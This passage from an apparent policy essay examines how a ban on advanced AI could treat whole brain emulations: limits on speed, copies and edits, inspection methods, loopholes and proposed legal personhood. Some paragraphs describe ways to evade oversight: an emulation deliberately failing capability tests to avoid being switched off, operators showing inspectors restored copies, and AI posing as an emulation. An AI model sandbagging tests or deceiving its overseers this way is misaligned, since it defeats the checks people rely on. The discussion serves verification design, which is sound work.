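| Increase that number by another 10% | She would hardly notice the difference |
| Repeat until she can hold a million | Each increase is the same percentage as the one before |

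Increasing the number of items she can hold in mind from seven to a million takes 125 steps of 10% each. At one step a month, the engineers would finish in about ten and a half years. The woman starts as a patient with epilepsy. By the end, she could keep every line of a large computer program in mind at once, and no human could follow her reasoning. Wherever a yes-or-no rule draws the line, it has to put two almost identical versions of her on opposite sides.

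This argument is a form of the paradox of the heap, in which removing one grain never seems to turn a heap of sand into something else. The first woman and the last may still differ, and a line can still be drawn between them. The law often draws arbitrary lines, and eighteen is a workable voting age even though nobody changes much on their birthday. But age is a single number that anyone can check. Edits differ in kind as well as in size, and no single scale ranks a cure for depression against a better memory.

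The earlier evidence from antidepressants and brain injuries suggests that small changes to the program could cause large changes in the person. Hormones, stress and lack of sleep also affect learning and memory. An engineer could therefore alter somebody's personality by changing one number in the rules for one kind of receptor, because those rules apply wherever that receptor occurs. This might change the person more than deleting millions of connections would. The engineer who lifts the woman's depression might also change how much she cares about other people, without intending to or noticing.

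Shulman expects most alterations to make an emulation impaired or mentally ill, and a few to make it more productive. Researchers would find the useful ones by trying many on different copies, deleting the failures and building on the successes. He thinks employers facing strong competition might have to adopt edits that raised output even at some risk of insanity or changed values. A ban on AI wouldn't remove this pressure if companies could still compete by editing legal emulations.

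The woman's consent gives her some protection, but less as the edits add up, because after the first few the engineers have already changed the person who is consenting. If one edit happens to make her more ambitious, she will be more eager for the next, and her agreement will then show little about what she would have wanted at seventy.

An enforcer could avoid the chain by forbidding every edit. This would be cruel to a sick emulation, especially if engineers knew how to correct the mistake in the functional model that caused the sickness. The enforcer would also still have to argue about what counts as an edit. Her living brain could have had coffee or an antidepressant, and it is hard to see why simulated coffee should be legal if changing the same receptors directly is a crime. A more humane rule would allow any change that doctors could lawfully make to a biological patient. That would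 permit the first two edits in the table and rule out the last. But the limit would move as medicine improved, and some of the people who most want a ban on AI also want medicine to make humans much smarter.

Chalmers expects uploading to lead to enhancement in the long run, because only an enhanced, fully nonbiological mind could match other machines in speed and capacity. A permanent ban should leave fewer such machines to match. But people would still want better memories, and the careful enhancement Yudkowsky imagined for his hundred uploads would involve much the same chain of edits as the woman's.

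### Emulations altered from the start

Some emulations would differ from their originals before anyone switched them on. A scan is unlikely to capture everything an emulation needs, and machine learning is the obvious way to fill the gaps. How much this matters depends on what engineers train the emulation to match.

Kording and colleagues want to train a model to predict how real cells behave, so that researchers can check it against other real cells. It would be easier to adjust the unknown settings until the whole simulation did something useful, such as holding a conversation or remembering a list. In 2024, Janne Lappalainen and colleagues similarly took the wiring of the fly's visual system from a connectome and trained the unknown settings until the network could detect motion. They found that many of its simulated neurons responded much as real ones do.

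That result is encouraging for vision, where the wiring is well known and there are few ways to do the task well. It is less encouraging for character, because many learning rules could make a simulated brain learn well, but only some would make it learn as a particular person did. Training an emulation to be useful therefore makes the slow change of character described earlier more likely, even though the operator could truthfully say that nobody had edited the emulation since it started.

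Engineers could also compress a working emulation by training a smaller neural network to reproduce what it does, which AI developers call distillation. The low estimates of the computing needed to match the brain's abilities suggest this might cut the computing an emulation needs several hundredfold, though nobody knows whether it would. If it worked, the economic obstacles to mass copying would disappear. A single H100 might run one compressed emulation, and the chips operating in March 2026 could have run about 20 million of them instead of a few hundred full-sized copies.

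Compression would probably work best for reproducing the next few seconds of behaviour, because an emulation quickly produces many examples of it. It is much harder to capture how a person's beliefs and loyalties develop over years. Engineers might have to run the full emulation for years to record these changes, and if the emulation is conscious, somebody would have to live through those years to provide the training data. A company in a hurry would skip this step, and its product could sound exactly like the person but have no reliable long-term character.

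A compressed emulation is trained on data from a full emulation, but it no longer runs the brain's own causal process. It is therefore an imitation rather than an emulation, and an enforcer has no more reason to trust it than other trained AI. A gap-filled emulation is harder to classify because part of it is a copy of the brain. Enforcers should ask which parts engineers trained and what they trained them to match, and should be most suspicious of the rules that govern learning.

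### Four possible lines

A limit on speed would be simple to state and fairly simple to check, since an inspector can count how many steps the simulation runs per second. The inspector would also need to know how much brain time each step covers, or an operator could double the speed by doubling the length of the steps. The obvious limit is human speed, because an emulation and its supervisors would then experience time at the same rate, and there is no comparable reason to choose 2 or 5 times human speed. The main weakness of a speed limit is that an operator could run more copies instead. Five copies at human speed live through as many person-years as one emulation at 5 times human speed. They couldn't finish a single train of thought five times sooner, but they could divide up most large projects.

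Limiting each person to one running copy would directly address the coordinated groups that Shulman describes. At present, extra copies would also be hard to hide because each one needs so many chips. The limit wouldn't stop an operator from scanning a thousand different people, but they would disagree with each other and be much harder to organize into a single group. The limit is weakest in its definition of a copy, because an operator could make a small edit to each one and claim that they were different people. After twenty years of separate lives, the claim might be true. To enforce the limit, someone would have to decide how different two minds must be before they stop being copies.

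The reason for trusting an emulation most directly supports a limit on how far it can differ from the original, but that difference is also the hardest thing to measure. Comparing the files wouldn't work, because ordinary life constantly changes a brain's connections, and a year at university may change more of them than a harmful edit would. Comparing behaviour has a similar problem, since grief or a religious conversion can also greatly change how a person behaves.

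An inspector might do better by checking where the changes came from. The functional model's rules determine how each neuron should change, given the signals it receives. If the operator had to record those signals, the inspector could replay a random sample of neurons and look for changes the rules didn't explain. This wouldn't require running a second copy of the person. If an edit had altered one neuron in every 10,000, a sample of 50,000 would include at least one of them with probability

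1 − 0.9999^50,000 ≈ 99.3%

The check could miss an edit to a few carefully chosen cells, and it couldn't detect learning rules that were wrong from the start. It also doesn't distinguish cures from enhancements, so somebody would still have to decide which edits to allow.

A limit on measured capability would best match the reason for banning AI. Chalmers calls AI that is more intelligent than the most intelligent human "AI+", and a ban could allow any emulation below that level. The woman with the growing working memory would reach the limit long before she could hold a million things in mind. This limit would also avoid arguments about what counts as an edit.

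A test of intelligence might not detect speed. Chalmers assumes that making a mind faster, with no other relevant change, doesn't make it more intelligent. On an exam with no time limit, an emulation running at 1,000 times human speed would get the same mark as its original. Testing copies one at a time would also miss what they could do as a group. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence*, a preliminary survey, suggests that groups often outperform individuals of similar average intelligence, so a thousand copies could each pass as an ordinary person and still be highly capable together. An emulation could also fail questions on purpose, and anyone who expected to be switched off for scoring too high would have a strong reason to.

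A capability limit would also allow one of the worst edits. Engineers could remove an emulation's wish to refuse orders without making it cleverer, so it would still pass the test. The table compares how the four lines would treat this and the other cases.

| Case | Speed limit | Copy limit | Distance limit | Capability limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One copy at 5 times human speed | Caught | Missed | Missed at first | Caught only by timed tests |
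| A thousand copies at human speed | Missed | Caught | Missed at first | Caught only by testing the group |
| Working memory of a million items | Missed | Missed | Caught | Caught |
| Edited to obey every order | Missed | Missed | Caught, if inspectors find the edit | Missed |
| Gaps filled by training for usefulness | Missed | Missed | Caught only if records show what the scan lacked | Missed, if its abilities are ordinary |

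No single limit covers every change, but one limit could cover both speed and copying. An enforcer could multiply the number of running copies by their speed and limit the total. A single emulation at human speed scores 1, and a thousand copies at 5 times human speed score 5,000. A limit of 1 has a clear justification, because it gives the emulated person as much time in a year as anyone else has. Any higher limit would depend on a judgement about how much extra thinking society can safely supervise.

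Speed and the number of copies can each be capped at 1, but edits have no equivalent limit. Banning all edits would prevent treatment of the woman's epilepsy, and a limit on measured capability would address only edits that make someone cleverer. To allow treatment but forbid edits that make someone obedient, an enforcer would have to judge what each proposed edit does to the person, and would need people competent to do so for as long as the ban lasted.

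## How could emulations be used to get round a ban?

An exemption for emulations would attract people who have no interest in emulation. Under a ban, an operator would struggle to get tens of thousands of AI chips legally, but a licence to run an emulation would justify having them. The operator might then use the chips to train ordinary AI, or register an AI as an emulation. Emulated researchers might do forbidden research, and somebody might gradually change a legal emulation into the kind of mind the ban's drafters wanted to prevent.

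An enforcer could close most of these loopholes by inspecting emulations more closely, but this can mean inspecting a person's mind. Some remedies expose far more of that person's private life than others.

### Using the chips for something else

MIRI's draft treaties ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. At its full rated speed, a cluster of 20,000 H100-equivalents would reach that limit in

10^24 ÷ (20,000 × 9.9 × 10^14) ≈ 50,500 seconds ≈ 14 hours

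Training rarely uses chips that fully, and at 40% use the run would take about 35 hours. An unmodified emulation needs a larger cluster, which could finish the run sooner.

| H100 chips licensed for one emulation | Time to 10^24 FLOP at full use | Time at 40% use |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 14 hours | 35 hours |
| 44,000 | 6.4 hours | 16 hours |
| 62,500 | 4.5 hours | 11 hours |

One such run probably wouldn't be a disaster, because Scher and colleagues set the limit below the level at which they expect AI to be dangerous with current algorithms. But 44,000 chips at 40% use could do about 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP in a month, roughly eleven times the figure Scher and colleagues list for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model.

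The computing limit fails here because it depends on inspectors knowing what the chips are doing. An operator who runs an emulation day and night for years would have an explanation for needing the chips, and could also use the emulation as an excuse for lighter inspection. Article VII of the agreement allows more automated checks and less physical access at sensitive sites. The operator could ask for the same treatment to protect the emulated person's privacy, and the request would sound reasonable.

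Surprise inspections would be too slow. Under Article X, a country has 24 hours to admit inspectors after the Executive Council unanimously calls for a challenge inspection, and 44,000 chips could finish the run in 16 hours. The enforcer would need continuous on-site monitoring, which the agreement already requires for declared clusters.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) divides checks on exported chips into checks of location, user and use. An operator who diverted an emulation's cluster to AI work would pass the first two, since the chips would be in the right building and belong to a licensed owner. Only a check of use would catch the diversion.

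A sensor on the power supply might do this without looking at the emulation's data. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of an Nvidia H200 chip and made 930 five-second recordings while it ran 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work. Their software used only the power draw to distinguish between AI training, ordinary AI use and non-AI computing, with 97% accuracy, even for models it hadn't seen before.

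The test covered only one chip, and a data centre would be harder. With a 3% error rate, each reading of 44,000 chips would mislabel about 1,300, so inspectors would have to look for patterns across many chips and many readings. Nobody has an emulation to record, so it's unclear which of the three categories one would resemble. But the probe would reveal very little about the emulated person's private life, though it might show when they were asleep.

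*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way for an operator to prove that a cluster ran no undeclared work. This would be stronger evidence, but it wouldn't show whether the declared work was legal. If a cluster runs an emulation, its inputs and outputs include everything the person sees, hears and says. Keeping fingerprints of that traffic is much less intrusive than keeping the traffic itself, but inspectors who doubted a declaration would probably want to see some of the original data.

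The enforcer could also make the hardware bad at training AI. Brain simulation barely uses the matrix-multiplication circuits that give AI chips their speed, and Article VII already lets the enforcer restrict the speed and precision of chips' calculations. If 62,500 chips could do only ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, the illegal run would take a week at 40% utilization instead of 11 hours. On a purpose-built machine with a huge memory and only the processing power the emulation needed, it would take at least a month.

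This remedy does not reduce anyone's privacy, but the enforcer would have to keep track of the new machines. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) points out that an agreement has to specify which types of chip it tracks. A chip designed for emulations might not be on the list, even if it later turned out to be good at running AI. Scher and colleagues' definition of an AI chip partly deals with this, because it can include hardware that was designed for other purposes but could be effectively repurposed for AI.

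### An AI that poses as an emulation

If the law exempted any program that behaves as a particular person would, a language model trained on that person's messages and recordings might qualify. A definition based on behaviour would fail to exclude AI, because AI can imitate how a person behaves.

Language models now imitate people so well that a good conversation is almost no evidence. Suppose an inspector thinks a program is equally likely to be an emulation or an AI, and that 95% of emulations and 90% of AIs posing as them would pass an interview. After a pass, the probability that it is an emulation is

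0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.90) ≈ 51%

The first emulations may also be confused or damaged. If only 60% of them could pass the test, a pass would lower the probability that a newcomer was a real emulation to 40%, so the inspector should be slightly suspicious of one who was fluent and relaxed.

The program's origins are better evidence. A real emulation began as a living person, who left behind medical records, relatives and a death certificate. There should also be the brain scan itself and a record of who handled the brain between the hospital and the microscope. Somebody could forge the paperwork, but consistent images of a whole brain would be much harder to fake.

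Those images are expensive to keep. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that imaging a human brain would produce 2 to 2.8 billion terabytes of data. The best compression they mention, 128-fold, would reduce this to about 16 to 22 million terabytes. At a cloud price of about $20 per terabyte per month, storage would cost roughly $310 million to $440 million a month, so even an honest laboratory might well delete most of the images. Inspectors should therefore choose a random sample of images during the scan for permanent storage, and have the laboratory preserve some of the tissue.

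They could then check whether the program matches the brain. At each place in the sample, they would trace the neurons again from the images and compare the result with the program's original wiring. If 5% of that wiring had no basis in the scan, a check of 100 random places would find at least one mismatch with probability

1 − 0.95^100 ≈ 99.4%

Tracing also produces innocent errors, so inspectors would need to know how many to expect.

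The program must also work like a brain, with the plasticity and chemical signalling that any emulation needs. Zanichelli and colleagues stress that a model can have all the right parts and still be inaccurate, and that the field has no standard tests of accuracy. They recommend testing how models respond to controlled disturbances.

That kind of test could also catch an operator who kept a genuine brain model on the machine but used a language model to generate the speech. With the person's consent, inspectors could simulate a mild sedative acting on the brain model's receptors. If the speech didn't change at all, something other than the simulated brain would probably be producing it.

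Behaviour over several months can support this evidence. An emulation should slowly improve at a new skill, forget some of what it learned and get tired. It should also remember events that nobody wrote down but that relatives can confirm. An AI with good notes could imitate much of this, so observation works better as a check on the scan than as a substitute for it.

Checking the scan's history is the least intrusive option, because it mostly exposes the original person's medical records. Comparing the wiring is riskier. Nobody can read memories from a wiring map today, but an inspector's copy could still exist if somebody learns how. Inspectors should make the comparison at the operator's site and take nothing away, as Article IV of the draft agreement requires when they review training data. Asking about undocumented memories is probably the most intrusive option, since the emulation and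 its relatives would have to tell officials things they had told nobody else. Each memory also loses its value as a test once it is on record.

### Emulated researchers

A research ban would apply to emulated people too, but they could break it in ways that inspectors aren't looking for. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 possible ways to check that nobody is doing forbidden research. Many rely on the relevant experts being few and identifiable, and Scher estimates that there are thousands or tens of thousands of them.

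The group that matters most may be much smaller. Scher and colleagues cite David Luan, who led Amazon's AGI laboratory and said he would trust fewer than 150 people with a huge computing budget to build a leading model. The largest data centre in May 2026 could have held 17 full copies of one such person. If the copies ran at 5 times human speed, which is a generous assumption, they would do the work of 85 people, but a register of researchers might list them all under one name.

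Emulations wouldn't need many extra chips to do AI research. Scher reports that researchers developed about half of the new methods in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with fewer than 8 H100-equivalents. Eight is half the treaty's threshold for a regulated cluster, so anyone with the money could legally own enough chips. Expertise is harder to get, but copying an emulated researcher would multiply it. Researchers would still need larger and more visible experiments to test whether their ideas worked at scale.

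Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence gathering to be the most effective ways of finding secret projects. An emulation would make a poor whistleblower because its operator controls every message it sends. The draft agreement offers whistleblowers asylum, but an emulation couldn't leave unless somebody moved several petabytes of data. Interviews could also fail, because an operator could have one copy do the forbidden work and then show inspectors a copy restored from an earlier saved state. The restored copy would honestly remember nothing about the work, so even a perfect lie detector wouldn't help.

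The enforcer could require a private line to inspectors that the operator can't cut. It could also require a tamper-resistant log of every start, stop, copy and restoration, and count each running copy as a separate researcher. The log would record when the person was running, but not what they thought or said.

Inspectors could check an emulation's work by monitoring the computers it uses rather than the emulation itself. Scher suggests installing monitoring software on researchers' work devices and having AI review their code and report only what matters for compliance. Both methods would work for emulated researchers and would reveal no more about them than about human ones.

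An enforcer that classified emulations as AI might go much further. Scher's list includes software that examines all of an AI's inputs and outputs on monitored chips. He notes that intensive monitoring of AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people. Applied to an emulation, this software would record every conversation the person had, and the enforcer might consider it acceptable to record their neurons too. Scher warns that governments could misuse research monitoring for political repression. An emulated person would be especially exposed because they could never leave the monitored chips.

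### Changing a legal emulation by small steps

The definition can also fail after an emulation has been approved. The chain of edits that began with a cure for epilepsy could happen under a licence, with an inspector approving each edit.

The draft agreement has a similar procedure for AI training, in which the enforcer approves a set of small modifications in advance and the operator reports each one it makes. This procedure is sensible for a training run that lasts weeks, but an emulation might live for centuries. If each approval let some ability rise 5% above its level in the last approved version, fifteen approvals would double it. The enforcer should compare every new version with the original scan and limit the total change.

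Repairs could lead to the same result. Suppose an operator replaces a faulty part of the simulated brain with a trained neural network, then replaces another part a year later. Zanichelli and colleagues call a model "whole brain" if it includes at least 90% of the brain's neurons. That is a reasonable scientific convention but would be a bad legal test. Ten percent of the brain's neurons is 8.6 billion, and the cortex has only about 16 billion, so an operator could replace half of it with ordinary AI and still meet the 90% standard.

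Outside tests might reveal the effects of modifying an emulation. Scher suggests testing AI models for unexplained gains in ability, and treats such gains as a reason to investigate, not as proof of a violation. For an emulation, the original person's school and work records would give a rough baseline. Inspectors could also limit the size of the machine. An emulation that had grown far beyond a human brain would need more memory, and checking the amount of memory wouldn't reveal anything private. But this check would miss edits that made the existing brain work better.

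To limit the total change, somebody has to keep a record of every edit. This would be among the most intimate medical records ever kept, describing each treatment for depression or addiction by the neurons it changed. Under Scher and colleagues' agreement, the enforcer shares all the information it holds with the United States and China. It would be better for an independent doctor to keep the record and tell the enforcer only whether the emulation was still within its limits.

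### Would anybody bother?

Where advanced AI is legal, nobody would use emulation to get it. An emulation is probably decades away and would cost $770 million to $1.1 billion a year to run on current chips. The 44,000 chips it needs could instead run thousands of copies of a leading language model.

Under a ban, the main obstacle to training AI would be getting a large cluster that inspectors didn't expect to be used for it. The illegal training run described above would use only about $1.4 million of chip time. An exemption for emulations could provide cover for such a cluster, so it would become more useful to a cheat as the ban became more effective.

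The operator would need only a believable plan to make an emulation, so this problem could arise years before emulation is possible. A simple precaution would be not to license a large cluster until inspectors have checked the laboratory's complete scan.

High costs make it harder to pass off an AI as an emulation, at least at first, because the operator would have to run something that looked like a brain on tens of thousands of chips. But emulations will arrive late, so the first impostors might appear when the enforcer has few or no genuine emulations to compare them with.

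The cost objection is strongest against emulated researchers. Seventeen copies running at 5 times human speed would cost about $13 billion a year, or roughly $150 million per person-year of work. A human willing to break the law would be far cheaper. Scher guesses that criminalising the research would cut the effort going into it to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, so there would still be some people to recruit.

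Scher and colleagues would also let people keep using existing AI models under supervision. Scher expects AI systems to be doing a substantial share of AI research by the time any agreement starts, so a secret project would probably try to misuse those models before turning to emulations. If a stricter ban shut the models down, the project could still use human researchers instead of emulations.

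This part of the objection is weaker if emulations arrive later, because they would probably be cheaper. If a ban on chip research slowed the fall in computing costs to 10% a year, the cheapest unmodified emulation would cost about $68 million a year in 2049, Schons's optimistic date for a human emulation, and about $23,000 a year in 2125, the neuroscientists' median date. Costs may not fall steadily for a century, but if they did, an emulated researcher would eventually be cheaper than a human one.

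High costs would do less to discourage an operator from making a legal emulation superhuman through a series of small changes. If each change was legal, the operator wouldn't have to hide anything, and under a ban there might be no cheaper legal way to create a superhuman mind. The process would be slow, so the enforcer would have years to notice it if somebody was still comparing the emulation with the original scan.

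## Does research towards emulation produce AI on the way?

Research towards emulation could also weaken a ban long before anyone makes an emulation. To build a working copy of a brain, researchers have to find out how brains learn, and AI developers could use that knowledge as soon as somebody published it.

Some critics conclude that emulation research is harmful by default, even though they would welcome a finished emulation as a defence against dangerous AI. They expect most projects that make real progress to solve between 5% and 95% of the problem, which would produce only partial emulations.

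### From a piece of brain to an AI

An accurate model of how one neuron changes over weeks would be a partial emulation, as would a simulated patch of cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. Researchers will probably make these long before they can copy a person, because some parts of the brain are much easier to study than others. The cortex repeats similar circuits many times, so a model of one small piece may work for much of the rest. But a rare type of cell deep in the brain may need years of separate study.

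Suppose a laboratory releases a working emulation of a mouse as a step towards a human one. Although the emulated mouse is harmless, an AI company could take the part that models its cortex, enlarge it about a thousandfold to the size of a human cortex, and train the result on useful tasks. Ordinary machine learning could fill any gaps in the model with whatever worked, whether or not brains work that way.

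A company using this research to build an AI product would have an easier job than a laboratory building a trustworthy emulation, because the product needs only whatever makes a person intelligent, while the emulation also needs whatever makes them decent. Critics see a precedent in AI safety research, where people trying to make advanced AI safe had to study how it works, and some of what they published helped others build more capable systems.

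The weakest step in this argument is the assumption that AI developers would want to use the brain's methods. They have taken little from neuroscience in recent years. The critics reply that neuroscience hasn't yet advanced enough to offer them much. That may be right, but the record fits equally well with developers having found better methods of their own.

A ban would strengthen the argument that emulation research could lead to AI. While AI research is legal, companies make rapid progress anyway, and a few ideas from a brain laboratory would add little. If a ban closed the AI laboratories but allowed neuroscience to continue, emulation research could become one of the main legal sources of new ideas for AI.

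### Secrecy and blind copying

The critics think it implausible that a project this large and long could keep its partial results secret until it had a whole emulation. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a memo sceptical of emulation's usefulness, includes an estimate that scanning one human brain in a year would take about 16,000 microscopes and 1,000 to 2,000 laboratory workers. Some of those people would change jobs, and rivals could learn where to look from even a rumour that a method worked. An enforcer would also have trouble permitting a sealed laboratory, since inspectors couldn't distinguish it from a secret AI project without going inside.

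Engineers who tried to copy the brain without understanding it would still be able to copy a piece of cortex before they could copy a whole brain. With an imaginary scanner that recorded every atom, they could simulate the atoms and never learn how the brain works, but real projects have to simplify, test their methods on small pieces of tissue and use machine learning where data are missing. Each of these steps produces a partial emulation or the tools to make one.

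Engineers could instead freeze the connections between neurons, which would keep the brain's learning method out of the program. But the emulation might then behave like the person for only a minute or so, and the critics guess that it would be about as useful as existing language models.

### What a brain map reveals

Some AI safety researchers agree that a project aimed at a complete human emulation would probably do harm, but they make an exception for mapping the brain's connections because they think it would teach people more about alignment than about capability.

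In their view, the dangerous knowledge is how the cortex works out something new. Neuroscientists have already published tens of thousands of papers on the mouse cortex, and a map of the whole brain would add little, because it records the connections at one moment, not how they formed. Language models are evidence for this, since researchers can read every number inside one and still understand only part of how it works.

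By contrast, the regions behind innate drives, like the hypothalamus, seem to contain a few thousand small groups of neurons, each with its own function, such as tracking loneliness. Neuroscientists carefully characterise about ten of these groups a year, so 3,000 groups would take 300 years. A connectome would show which groups connect to which, and so which to study first. AI developers are unlikely to do this work, because they can build capable systems without knowing where compassion comes from, but people trying to give an AI good motives might need the results.

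The critics answer that funders have often failed to tell helpful research from harmful research, so funders shouldn't be much reassured by a good case for one project. They add that a map of the whole brain includes the cortex, whether or not researchers want to map it. They also argue that research that avoids the question of how intelligence works may be safe only because it also avoids the hardest part of alignment.

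A permanent ban would reduce the benefit of this knowledge, because nobody could legally build the AI it was meant to align. The knowledge might still help an enforcer check whether an edit or a modelling error had changed how much an emulation cared about other people. It seems reasonable to base the exception for mapping on what each project would reveal. An AI developer would learn very little from a study of the mouse hypothalamus, but a great deal from a study of how connections in the cortex change during learning.

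### How much faster would AI arrive?

The memo also estimates that a $100 million investment in emulation research would bring AI forward by about a day. The estimate comes from an appendix, and the memo's author says the AI model Claude mostly wrote the appendices, but the reasoning is easy to check.

It assumes that neuroscience contributes 3% of AI progress. A year of neuroscience then brings AI forward by 3% of a year, or about 11 days. The relevant kinds of neuroscience cost $1–2 billion a year, so $100 million buys about 7% of a year's work:

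0.03 × 0.07 × 365 days ≈ 0.8 days

The 3% is a judgement. Neuroscience influenced perhaps 20% of the major inventions in deep learning over the field's whole history, about 5% in the past 15 years and almost none in the past five. The neuroscientist David Sussillo also says the two fields have diverged, in The Transmitter's *Neuroscience gave AI its start. What happens now?* (2026). But an average may not reveal a small chance of a large discovery. If neuroscience had a 20% chance each decade of finding something that saved AI developers five years, the expected gain would be one year per decade, or 10%. With this and other pessimistic assumptions, the memo's estimate rises to about four days.

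These figures describe a world where companies spend $100–200 billion a year on AI research. A ban would remove most of that spending, and neuroscience could then account for a much larger share of the remaining progress. A human emulation would also cost far more than $100 million. The table repeats the calculation for larger shares and a larger budget.

| Neuroscience's share of AI progress | $100 million investment | $10 billion investment |
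|---|---|---|
| 3%, the memo's central figure | 0.8 days | 11 weeks |
| 10%, allowing for a large discovery | 2.6 days | 8 months |
| 50%, a guess for a world with a ban | 13 days | 3.5 years |

The figures in the last column are probably too high, because a hundred times as much money rarely produces a hundred times as much progress. The calculation also treats emulation research as average neuroscience. Emulation research focuses unusually directly on how brains learn, so the one-day estimate should give an enforcer little reassurance.

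### Flourish

The startup Flourish already wants to turn brain research into AI. It raised $500 million in June 2026, at a $2.5 billion valuation, to look for what its founders call the brain's "core algorithm". According to SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (2026), Bezos supplied about a fifth of the money. Flourish plans to equip a neuroscience laboratory with electron microscopes and study cortical columns, small structures that may be central to how the cortex processes information. It reportedly expects a breakthrough within five years.

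Flourish wants to use the partial emulation as the basis of a system called Cortex AI, and isn't trying to copy a person. Tech Times' *Jeff Bezos Bets On Flourish* (2026) gives the system's power target as 20 to 50 watts, about what a laptop uses. The human brain uses roughly 20 watts, and Flourish says a server-grade graphics card uses about 30 times as much, or 600 watts.

A limit on chips or computing would probably miss such a system. Suppose it does as much arithmetic per watt as an H100 drawing 600 watts. The limits in MIRI's draft treaties would then apply as follows.

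| | 20-watt system | 50-watt system |
|---|---|---|
| Operations per second | 33 trillion | 83 trillion |
| Running time before the operator must report it (10^22 FLOP) | 9.6 years | 3.8 years |
| Running time before it breaks the training ban (10^24 FLOP) | 960 years | 384 years |
| Systems needed to reach the 16-chip threshold | 480 | 192 |

A more efficient processor would reach the limits sooner, and SiliconANGLE reports that Flourish is talking to a chipmaker about one that could run its model. Flourish might need a large cluster to develop the system, and inspectors could see that cluster. But Flourish plans a "model that can learn continuously" on consumer devices, and a system that keeps learning after it is sold may need less training beforehand.

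A ban that covered only machine learning would lead to disputes over whether the brain's method counts as machine learning. The broader definitions of AI in the proposed bans would cover Cortex AI, and a ban based on ability would forbid it if it became capable enough. Enforcers would still have to find it, and they couldn't search every house for a device that uses as much power as a laptop. The article on research in MIRI's first draft could stop the work earlier, since it restricts AI paradigms beyond machine learning.

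Flourish may well fail. Tech Times points out that it hasn't shown a working system, that the brain may have no single core algorithm, and that engineers have worked on brain-inspired chips for years without displacing graphics cards. The Next Web's *The man who built Internet Explorer wants to teach AI to think* says that Flourish is designing algorithms and architectures rather than chips. If it succeeded, the result would be harder to contain, because algorithms are much easier to copy than chip factories.

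Efficient AI also doesn't have to come from neuroscience. Flapping Airplanes, a laboratory founded in late 2025, raised $1 billion to train AI with less data and computing, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B*. An enforcer that stopped all brain research would still have to police companies like this one.

### Restricting scans, models of learning or running programs

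The enforcer could intervene when researchers scan brains, when they model how brains learn, or only when somebody runs a dangerous program. Intervening earlier gives more protection but hinders science more.

Large scanning projects would be fairly easy to restrict because they need so many microscopes. But neuroscientists mostly study learning through small experiments on living tissue, which a scanning rule wouldn't affect. Under such a rule, neuroscience would lose its complete wiring maps, including the ones that could explain innate drives, and medicine would lose a way to find faulty wiring in brain disorders. A narrower rule could cover only mammals, since worms and flies have no cortex. That would still allow the path to emulation that Davy Deng, a doctoral student at MIT's McGovern Institute, considers most promising, which starts with a small worm.

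Restricting models of learning would address the danger more directly, but it would also hinder medicine the most. Memory loss, addiction and recovery from a stroke all involve changes in how neurons connect. Researchers would find it harder to learn why a drug helps or harms patients, and they couldn't run some mental health experiments on a computer before trying them in living subjects, as Schons describes. A careful rule could probably still allow implants that help people with brain and spinal cord conditions move and communicate, such as those in The Transmitter's *Building brain-computer interfaces at a neurotech company* (2026), because they can work without a detailed model of how the brain learns.

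A rule on learning research would also be hard to enforce against small studies, where it would matter most. The memo estimates that a million measurements of the brain's learning rules would cost about $100 million, and a hundred million would cost $5–10 billion. An enforcer would notice a programme of that size. But researchers worked out a classic learning rule for one type of connection from only about a hundred recordings. The enforcer could therefore stop a full emulation and still miss a small study that gave an AI developer a useful idea. Ideas are also hard to contain once they are out. When the United States tried to control exports of encryption code, the code spread anyway and a federal court found the controls unconstitutional.

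*We probably shouldn't solve consciousness* goes further for a different reason. It proposes regulating neuroscience to prevent anyone from creating artificial consciousness. If such a rule covered all research into how brains produce experience, it could also stop work on anaesthesia and coma.

Restricting only what people run on computers would hinder science the least. Researchers could still scan brains, study learning and publish their results, but they would need permission for their largest simulations. Medicine would lose little except some time spent getting licences. This would be the best choice if brain-like AI always needed a large cluster, but it would fail if Flourish reached its target.

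Nobody knows how small such an AI could be. An enforcer can relax a restriction later but can't withdraw a published algorithm, so it has some reason to act before such programs exist. It would do the least damage by leaving most scanning legal and controlling access to the most detailed models of learning in the cortex. Approved researchers could use these models on monitored computers to study disease, but couldn't download them or train them on general tasks. This would make medical research slower and less open, but forbidding the models altogether would hurt it far more.

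Somebody would still have to decide which models were dangerous, and the researchers' intentions would be a poor guide. Many people who work on new kinds of AI believe their work makes AI safer, and Flourish can truthfully call its search for the brain's algorithm an energy-saving project. Reviewers would do better to ask what an AI developer could build with the results.

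## What would a separate legal category for emulations look like?

A separate category would treat an emulation as a person and add rules for the things that biological people can't do. If the law instead classed emulations as forbidden AI, an enforcer could delete people. Classing them as ordinary persons would let an operator run a thousand copies of one, because ordinary law has never had to limit how many copies of a person exist.

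No country has such a category, but two sets of proposals cover much of what it might include. Sandberg wrote his for emulations. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) discusses digital minds of every kind and gives emulations only a few lines. Bostrom and Shulman call their ideas very tentative, and they thought it premature to ask governments for regulation.

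### A person with extra rules

The law could treat emulations as AI with some protections or as persons with some restrictions. The choice matters because drafters always forget things. If they forget to mention marriage or inheritance, for example, emulations can marry and inherit only if the law treats them as persons.

The kind of personhood matters too. A company is a legal person only by a convenient fiction, and a government can dissolve it. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025), which is about AI in general, describes a growing consensus that any good reason to grant an AI personhood is a reason to grant it full personhood, with fundamental rights that no government may suspend. An emulation would need full personhood because a right against deletion offers little protection if the enforcer can suspend it in an emergency.

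The table gives one version of the rules.

| Rule | Danger it addresses | Who checks | What it takes from the emulated person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody deletes an emulation or its latest saved state without its free consent | Killing a person | A court, with a saved state at a second site | Sole control over copies of their mind |
| Nobody torments it, isolates it or forces it to work | Abuse by the operator | An independent advocate with a private line to it | A little privacy |
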